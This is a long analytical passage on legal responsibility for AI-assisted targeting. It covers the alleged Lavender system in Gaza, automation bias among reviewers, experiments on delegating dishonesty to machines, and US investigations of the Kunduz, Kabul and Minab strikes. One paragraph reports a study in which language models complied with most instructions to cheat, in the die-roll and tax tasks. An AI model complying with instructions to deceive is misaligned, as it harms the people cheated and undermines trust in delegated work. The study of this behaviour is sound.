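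The same court would probably find that a drone's Iranian design does not, by itself, prove that Iran carried out an attack. A government may have better evidence but be unwilling to reveal how it got it. American officials said intelligence showed that the Abqaiq attack was launched from Iran, but most of that intelligence remained secret. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that any attribution standard would need to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. Such a rule is fair to the accused state, but it also protects a guilty one when the best evidence against it is secret, such as an intercepted phone call.

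### The "perfect war crime" argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argued early on that autonomous weapons would be ideal for a perfect crime. They wrote that an intelligent and ruthless proxy that nobody could trace back to a government would tempt governments to break the law without facing consequences. They compared such machines to medieval assassins, child soldiers, the Bay of Pigs invaders and the unidentified troops in Crimea in 2014. These comparisons weaken their case because all of those proxies were human.

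Englert and colleagues also foresaw that a government might excuse an atrocity as a "provably unavoidable" exception, because no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever carry out a particular instruction. They regard this excuse as a misuse of the mathematics, and they are right. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so an army can still test a particular munition or buy software simple enough to verify. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that each system's software meets its specification.

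Comparing autonomous weapons with older ones shows how much autonomy itself helps a government deny an attack. A sea mine explodes without a human decision, long after the people who laid it have left, and mines were at issue in the Corfu Channel, Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases. In Nicaragua, the court attributed the mines to the United States because it could establish who had employed the minelayers. The other mines were hard to attribute because whoever laid them was gone when they exploded, and several navies might have done it. Drones are hard to attribute for the same reason when their operators are far away, and their low cost increases the number of suspects. The attackers at Abqaiq did not need autonomy to make the attack deniable, because they struck from a distance and a proxy was willing to claim responsibility.

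Autonomy makes some difference to deniability. A munition that needs no radio link gives investigators no signal to trace to an operator. A preset missile needs no link either, but it works mostly against fixed targets, whereas a weapon that recognises its targets can also attack moving vehicles. An autonomous weapon may also need a smaller crew, which leaves fewer people who could reveal the attack. But its software may contain a target profile, a digital key or a recent update that links it to a maker. Few states can build the most advanced systems at first, which narrows the list of suspects until the technology spreads.

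Autonomy is more useful to a government that cannot plausibly deny owning a weapon but wants to deny intent. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets there, and its ally Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. A government whose weapons choose their own targets could also say that the software had misidentified the target. The weapon would still be the government's, but the excuse might persuade other governments not to retaliate. It might also defeat a claim for compensation if the law excuses reasonable mistakes.

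Englert and colleagues propose giving every machine a unique identity listing its country, manufacturer and model, backed by a secret key in tamper-resistant hardware and a public register. This would help after an accident, when the owner isn't trying to hide, but a government preparing a deniable attack would leave that hardware out.

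## Human approval of targets proposed by software

A government cannot easily blame its software for a bad strike if an officer approved the target. Armies that use decision-support systems therefore stress that a human decides. The approval lets a court identify a person who acted and examine that person's state of mind. But other people made many of the choices behind the strike before the officer saw the target, and the officer may have lacked both the time and the information to question those choices.

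### What a reviewer can check

Suppose an army's software rates every adult in a city from 1 to 100 by how closely their phone records resemble those of known fighters. A reviewer sees a name, an address, a rating of 84 and a button marked "approve". Given an hour, he could read the messages behind the rating, find out who carries the phone now, and ask whether the man left the armed group years ago. If he has only half a minute, he can check little more than that the record is complete and the rating is high enough, so he cannot distinguish a fighter from a civilian with the same rating.

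Someone other than the reviewer sets the score a person must reach for the software to propose them as a target. Suppose that at a threshold of 90, the software proposes 1,000 people, 50 of whom are civilians. A commander who wants more targets lowers the threshold to 80. The software then proposes another 1,000 people, whose records resemble the fighters' less closely, and 300 of them are civilians. The overall error rate has risen from 5% to 17.5%, but the only change on the reviewer's screen is the number of names.

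Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, traces the choices that come before the reviewer's. Commanders decide which class of people they may lawfully attack, what method will sort people into that class, and which features the method will use. A particular person is classified and located only after those decisions. Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Wolf argues that they must take precautions at every stage. He notes that earlier legal writing dealt mostly with the operator's time, knowledge and biases. His approach is more useful for assigning responsibility, because a careful reviewer can do little about bad training data.

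Reviewers may also stop scrutinizing targets because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that fast systems producing many targets lead reviewers to approve outputs when they should be questioning the intelligence. They also warn that, because courts judge commanders by what was reasonable in the circumstances, approval within seconds may start to look reasonable if it becomes normal.

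In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested over-reliance on AI. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers more likely to trust the software too much. Training would also achieve little without enough time to verify targets. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) recommends that commanders learn more about these systems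 and that armies allow enough time for verification.

### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known account of a rushed review is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza based mainly on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that software called Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had learned from the records of known members.

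Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

The officers said the only check left for junior targets was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups were thought to have no women. A senior officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second average that Mako and others cite appears to come from this one officer's description of his own work.

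Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night and, for junior targets, with unguided bombs. One officer said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. The officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

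They also described pressure to find more targets. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

### What is documented

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told the *Guardian*, which had received the officers' testimony from +972, that it used no artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says officers must also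 assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and combines intelligence on suspected militants | Both sides agree | It is a general-purpose database |
| Software rated people by their likeness to known militants | Footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by an Israeli commander | It does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist |
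| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | There is no such kill list |
| About 10% of those marked were not militants | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check | The military verifies the data, and the tools reduce errors |
| Reviewers checked only the target's sex | Unnamed officers; one gave the figure of 20 seconds | Analysts must examine every target independently |
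| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two unnamed officers, who gave different figures | Officers assess each strike individually |

The lecture is the strongest public evidence against the denial. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants, and said his unit had used it in May 2021. He said the unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, and he was speaking before the war, but his account makes it hard for the military to maintain that it has never used AI to predict who is a militant.

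All the evidence about how reviewers worked in practice comes from the officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* explains that outsiders cannot fully verify these accounts without access to the systems. Wolf and Andersin use the allegations as a case study but note that the facts are disputed or hard to check. Human Rights Watch (2024) has criticised four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza for relying on faulty data and rough approximations, but this criticism does not establish how long anyone spent approving a target.

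Some details make the officers' accounts more credible. Several described their own part in the killings, and B. defended the system while describing its flaws. He said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But their timelines do not fit together well. The army supposedly approved wholesale use of the lists two weeks into the war, yet one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two.

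Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both the IDF's account and the officers' account. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require analysts to examine every target and still give them more targets than they can examine.

Even if the officers' 90% figure is right, it is not the share of strikes that hit a militant. The check behind the figure apparently measured affiliation with Hamas, and one officer who worked with the data scientists said that the training examples included employees of a Hamas-run ministry and civil defence workers. Accuracy would also fall whenever officers lowered the threshold. Some errors arose later, as when a marked man gave his phone to his son or brother. The sex check could catch few of the errors. If 100 of every 1,000 people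 marked were not militants, and 20 of those 100 were women, it would remove the women and leave 80 errors among 980 men, or about 8%.

### The reviewer or the policy-maker

According to the officers, a reviewer who approved a man as a target knew that about one in ten of those listed was not a militant. The ICC would probably acquit the reviewer of intentionally attacking civilians because he believed that each man was probably a lawful target. It would acquit Costa, the colonel who knew her munition's error rate, for the same reason.

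A charge of launching a clearly excessive attack would be stronger, because it doesn't depend on mistaken identity. An officer who bombs a family home at night, expecting the family to be inside, knows that civilians will die. The question is then whether their deaths are clearly excessive for one junior militant. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped to run the air war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that his forces had typically allowed no civilian deaths when targeting a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. This policy is useful evidence of what an experienced air force considered proportionate, though it does not define the law.

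The main suspects on that charge would be the commander who approved the strike and whoever set the ceiling on civilian deaths. A reviewer who only confirmed that the target was a man did not decide how many civilians the strike could kill. Setting a ceiling is not a crime in itself, because officers may still weigh each attack that falls under it. The officers alleged that nobody weighed the individual attacks. If that is true, the ceiling replaced the judgment that the law requires, and a prosecutor could charge the person who imposed it with ordering the attacks that followed. The prosecutor would still have to prove that particular attacks were clearly excessive and that the accused knew they would be.

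Jurisdiction is another obstacle, because the Rome Statute contains this crime only for wars between states. When the ICC issued its warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant in 2024, it applied the law of international armed conflict to their alleged war crimes. But it also found that the law of non-international conflict governed the fighting between Israel and Hamas, so a defendant could argue that the crime does not cover attacks in that fighting.

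Command responsibility would add little on these facts. If the reviewers made honest mistakes, there is no crime for their superiors to answer for. If a strike commander did commit a crime while following the policy, the superiors who wrote the policy took part in it, so they are better charged with ordering the crime than with failing to prevent it. Under the Rome Statute, superior orders would excuse the strike commander's war crime only if the commander had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

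The reviewer is in a worse position if the IDF's account is correct. If the procedures required an independent examination and B. took 20 seconds, then B. broke the rules and might face discipline or a charge of negligence under national law. The written rule that makes the process look lawful would also protect his superiors, who could say that they had ordered him to do the job properly.

A prosecutor could test that defence with duty rosters. Examining 37,000 people for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day for two weeks would have about four and a half minutes per person. The number of analysts is hypothetical, but the army must know the real one. A commander who set a quota that left too little time for the required examination would find it hard to claim that he expected anyone to carry it out.

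Israel would be responsible for an unlawful strike whichever of these people made the decisive choice. Woodcock and Dorsey likewise think that using AI in targeting makes responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

### Cheating through a machine

These allegations cannot show whether software made Israeli officers more willing to accept civilian deaths, because nobody knows what the same officers would have done without it. In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare how people act with and without software, but only for much smaller wrongs.

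Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and others had to instruct a machine to do it. Of those who instructed a machine, one group wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3", another chose example reports to train the machine, and a third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

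About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data and 15% among those who used the dial. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would encourage cheating because they offered more plausible deniability, since somebody can turn a dial towards profit without telling the machine to lie. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar.

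The result depends on how people instruct the machine, not only on its being a machine. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, requests to cheat were not significantly more common with machines than with humans. In a later experiment on tax evasion, people instructing a machine intended to declare 83% of their income and people instructing a human 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

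The alleged Lavender policy combined explicit and vague instructions. Allowing 20 civilian deaths per junior militant is an explicit rule, and whoever wrote it had to state the number. Lowering a rating threshold is more like turning the dial in the experiments, because an officer who does it gets more targets without having to say that more of them will be civilians. If the experiments are any guide, prosecutors and lawmakers should worry more about thresholds than about written rules.

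Köbis and colleagues also compared how humans and machines responded to instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models tested, all since superseded, complied with about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Explicit prohibitions reduced compliance, but general reminders about honesty often did little. An army that replaces analysts with software may therefore lose some people who would have refused. A human reviewer can still refuse, as long as he has time to notice what he is approving.

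### Blaming the person who delegates

Deniability also depends on others accepting the excuse. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. For half the group, the delegate was another participant, and for the other half it was an algorithm with the same error rate. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

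In the machine group, when the outcome was bad, people who had relied on their own work received an average reward of 8.53 units, compared with 12.96 for those who had delegated to the algorithm. In the human group, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment.

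The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The extra leniency was worth 44 cents. Delegating to a machine reduced the penalty by only about 3.5 units more than delegating to a human did. Judging from the published figures, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the type of delegate made no difference. Participants did not exploit the leniency either, as the share who delegated to the algorithm (56%) was not significantly different from the share who delegated to a human (46%).

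Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany whom they held responsible in Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to blame the machine itself, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. Such a reaction would help an officer who says "the system chose", although the participants were reading a story and did not have to sentence anyone.

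However, some research suggests that delegating to software can make people more cooperative. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss, and they succeeded more often when members let artificial agents play for them. One explanation is that an agent follows its fixed instructions even when a person would be tempted to stop paying. An army could similarly use software to set a strict limit on civilian harm that angry officers could not relax during a battle. The same paper discusses an older experiment in which people who delegated to other humans chose the agents who would give the least to others, so people also delegate unpleasant choices without machines.

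A die-roll experiment can isolate one feature, such as a vague dial, and show that it changes behaviour, but not how much it would change a colonel's decisions. The participants risked a few cents and their self-respect, and hurt nobody they could see. A colonel has training, legal advisers and a career to protect, which may restrain him, but he also has superiors demanding targets and may have lost friends to the enemy. B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark fits the laboratory findings, but it is one man's recollection.

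Participants in the studies of blame could punish whomever they liked, whereas judges must find each element of a crime and ought to be less easily swayed by the presence of a machine. The experiments probably apply better to the people who decide whether a case reaches a judge, such as ministers, senior officers and voters.

### The moral crumple zone

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a different danger, that the human closest to an automated system will be blamed for its failure even though he had little control over what happened. She calls this a moral crumple zone, because the blame he takes protects the system and its makers, much as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot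 disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job, but the people who had designed a system that relied on a bored human's attention never faced trial.

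According to Feier and colleagues, the philosopher John Danaher argues that people want to punish someone for serious harm, but that there may be nobody who deserves punishment when a machine has caused it. He warns that this "retribution gap" increases the risk of scapegoating. A reviewer whose name is on an approval form would be an obvious target.

The deniability thesis and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone disagree about whether the reviewer is blamed. Under the deniability thesis, everyone involved can blame the software, so the reviewer escapes responsibility along with the commander. In a moral crumple zone, the reviewer takes the blame because he had the last chance to stop the strike, while the commander and the software's makers escape it. Senior people avoid responsibility on both views, so a general's acquittal would be consistent with either.

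Feier and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people placed less blame on a human who monitored an AI than on one who worked alone, which supports the case for deniability. Real accidents fit Elish's account better. One possible reason is that accident investigators look for a duty that somebody failed to perform, and in Arizona there was a driver whose only task was to watch. The puzzle experiment had no human intermediary between the algorithm and the person it harmed.

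Approving targets resembles the Arizona case more than the puzzles, because the army gives the reviewer a duty to check. He is unlikely to be convicted of a war crime, since an honest mistake is a defence, but that defence is weaker against a charge of negligence, and he may still lose his career. A commander who wanted protection would therefore have good reason to keep the approval step, issue written orders that reviewers examine each target independently, and set a pace too fast for them to do so.

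## What investigations of mistaken strikes find, and whom they punish

Before anyone can hold a reviewer, a commander or a minister responsible for a mistaken strike, someone has to establish what happened, and that person usually works for the armed force that carried out the strike. Three American cases show how such inquiries go. A gunship shelled a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, a drone hit a family's courtyard in Kabul in 2021, and missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. In Kunduz and Kabul, people chose the targets without suggestions from software, so those cases show how much accountability there was before anyone could blame an AI. American forces did use AI to help choose targets in the campaign that included Minab, though it may have played no part in the strike on the school.

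### How the US military investigates itself

Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* describes the American procedure for handling reports of civilian harm. Staff first check whether US forces were operating at the reported time and place. If so, they assess whether those forces "more likely than not" caused the harm, and many inquiries end there. A commander can also order an administrative investigation, often called a 15-6 after the army regulation that governs it. The commander appoints an officer, who takes statements, reviews records and recommends what to do next. If signs of a crime appear, the officer should refer the case to a criminal investigator.

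The article's two writers had helped study more than 200 of these investigations by Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. They found that investigating officers relied mainly on the military's own records, rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site, and often lacked training. Officers also tended to distrust reports from journalists and charities, who had often talked to witnesses the military had not interviewed.

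An officer whose administrative investigation concludes that a strike was an honest mistake has no reason to refer it for criminal proceedings, so usually no prosecutor or judge tests the evidence.

### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells at a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The intended target was a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and then their data link failed. When they entered the target's coordinates, the aiming system pointed to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. Just before opening fire, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that these were on the no-strike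 list. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the shelling had stopped by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

Officials changed their account several times in the first four days. They initially said that a strike on fighters threatening American troops might have damaged a nearby hospital. CENTCOM published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The investigation concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known that the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It suspended one officer from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed. MSF asked for an independent inquiry by a fact-finding commission established under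 Additional Protocol I, but the American and Afghan governments did not agree.

### Kabul

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, analysts used drones to follow a white Toyota around the city for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but the analysts thought he belonged to Islamic State and that the water containers in his car were explosives. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

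General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it a "righteous strike". The military admitted its error on 17 September 2021, a week after the *New York Times* published an investigation that identified Ahmadi. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then reviewed the case and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He said that video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss. He concluded that nobody had broken the law. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

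Said's report stayed classified. In 2023, the *New York Times* obtained parts of a separate CENTCOM investigation through a lawsuit. They showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and had concluded within hours that it had killed children. In its first public statement, the military had said there was no indication of civilian casualties.

The gravity of the mistakes does not easily explain the difference in punishment. In Kunduz, investigators could identify people who had failed to perform specific duties, such as checking coordinates against a list. In Kabul, many people had shared a wrong belief for eight hours, and Said treated the error as a failure of the process. That reasoning favours large organisations, because the more people contribute to a mistake, the easier it is to conclude that none of them deserves punishment.

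### The school in Minab

Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons on the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three hit the compound in quick succession. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Missile fragments, and video of a strike on the naval base next door, suggest that the missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States seems to operate among the countries in the war.

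Sources disagree about how many people died. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials put the number at more than 175 children and teachers. That toll would make the strike the US military's deadliest incident for civilians since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991. Itemised counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or families in the early weeks because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet.

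The school had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened separate entrances, removed the watchtowers, and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the main American target database, still listed the building as military. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that entry without checking it against recent images.

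The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that in 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one updated its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and American government auditors criticised the programme in 2020.

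Old data does not fully explain the error. The images used were reportedly seven years old, so they were taken about three years after the conversion and should already have shown the fence and the playground. Either nobody looked at them closely or nobody compared them with earlier ones.

CENTCOM may also have skipped target vetting, an optional procedure in American doctrine for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to omit it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an article by Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, relays a more serious CNN report from July 2026 that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the database that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date.

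### Whether software contributed

The Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon in the sense relevant here, because people give it the target. The question about AI concerns the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps officers match weapons to them. At the time, it also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials for the claim that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its most important targets. The Decoder says Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

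Early evidence suggested that Maven did not cause the error in Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought a common human error was the likely cause. A week later, Albergotti (2026), citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign, reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The base was a fixed site that would have been on a list compiled over many years. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the disaster, since a simple internet search would have found the school.

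This makes it unlikely that Maven proposed the building as a new target. But it might have imported the old entry and presented it among current targets, which would have made it look freshly checked. Just Security's targeting analysis raises this possibility, and says that investigators were reportedly examining whether AI tools had repeated the outdated classification or failed to flag it. The pace of the campaign may also have contributed. American forces reportedly hit over 3,000 targets in the first days, which left reviewers less time for each one. The Israeli officers who described Lavender reported the same problem.

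Nobody outside the military can confirm or rule out these possibilities without the inquiry's findings. Most of the people who told reporters that humans were to blame were anonymous, and some may have had a reason to protect the software's reputation, because the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI.

### Official denials and an unpublished report

Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that in the first week neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike, and an Israeli spokesperson said the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. President Trump blamed Iran. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said CENTCOM had ordered a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command.

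That general, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and CENTCOM then held on to it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, testified in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also called the case complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." An American official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

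Senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July, more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified version within a week, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). In early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently still not published it.

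The investigation needed someone who had no part in the strike, and a general from outside CENTCOM met that need. But CENTCOM, which had planned the attack, commissioned his work and received his report. His independence could protect the findings from bias, but it did not ensure that anyone outside the command would see them.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | 156 to more than 175 |
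| What went wrong | Crew mistook a hospital for a nearby building | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | Target database listed a school as part of a base |
| Software proposing targets | None | None | Used in the campaign; role in this strike unresolved |
| Military's finding | Breaches of the law of war, but no war crime | Errors, but no breach of law | Preliminary: US forces probably responsible |
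| What it published | Redacted report after seven months | Briefing; parts of a separate inquiry after a lawsuit | No report by early December, apparently |
| Punishment | 16 people, none criminally | None | None publicly known |

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Finding that a strike was a mistake ends most criminal cases, because an officer who sincerely believes she is aiming at a naval base does not intend to attack civilians. Even a court that accepted recklessness as enough to convict would have to find that she knew there was a serious chance the target was something else. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, considers the high bar for war crimes appropriate but says it leaves a loophole for accidents.

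In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo thinks a prosecutor could prove that the strike was a war crime. The prosecutor would have to show either that someone wilfully directed the attack at civilians or that it was indiscriminate. Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures in Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended such an attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

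She may be right about recklessness, but the facts she relies on do not establish it. An officer who looked at a current image would have seen the painted walls and playground, but there is no evidence in these facts that any officer looked at one. An officer who never looked may have been extremely careless without being reckless.

The reported database warnings could therefore matter more than anything else in the case. If a commander read that the entry for this building was years out of date and struck the building anyway, she knew of a particular danger and accepted it. If the warning was a routine notice attached to hundreds of entries, she knew only that some of them were probably wrong, and her position would be closer to that of Costa, the invented colonel who knew her munition's error rate. Similarly, an officer who released the second or third missile after learning that children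 were in the building could hardly claim a mistake, but if all three were already on their way, nobody had a chance to reconsider.

Just Security's targeting analysis is more cautious than Bo. It argues that an error based on an old database falls well short of the intent that the Rome Statute requires, and that command responsibility is also unlikely to apply unless somebody specifically warned the commanders. It reaches the second conclusion partly by applying to military commanders the Statute's test for *civilian* superiors, which is conscious disregard of clear information. The test for military commanders is whether they "should have known", and years of neglected entries might well satisfy it. The conclusion still seems right, because the prosecutor would also need a subordinate who had committed a crime, and an officer who innocently copied a bad entry had not committed one.

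In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and adds that the mission thought the school had been intentionally targeted, not hit by accident during an attack on the base. The missiles went where people had aimed them, but those people need not have meant to kill children. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, attributes the crime the mission found to a reckless failure to verify the target, and says the mission could have done more to make its case convincing.

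"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission had no access to the people who chose the target. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial there is unlikely.

The most likely charge is dereliction of duty, a modest charge under American military law that Just Security's analysis recommends. It requires proof that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it, but not that the accused meant to hit a school. Only uniformed personnel can commit the offence, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the DIA, or to Hegseth.

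### How blaming the AI protects people

Shortly before the war, Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled publicly over military uses of Claude, and after the strike many critics suspected that Claude had picked the school. Crootof thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake even if AI turns out to have played a part. In her view, the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed, and the important question is why the Pentagon had not fixed it.

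Her argument covers people whom blaming a faulty model would leave out. Officials kept a database from the 1980s as the main record of targets after auditors had criticised its replacement. Somebody may have decided to skip the vetting. Crootof adds that under President Biden the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and that under Hegseth it scrapped the related policies and eliminated the positions. If the public conclusion was that Claude had made an error, the natural remedy would be to replace Claude, and none of these people would have to explain their actions.

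Bo points out that officers can choose which data a system like Maven uses, and that such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks. If an officer gave the system an obsolete map or ignored its warning, the fault was human, even though the system made the recommendation.

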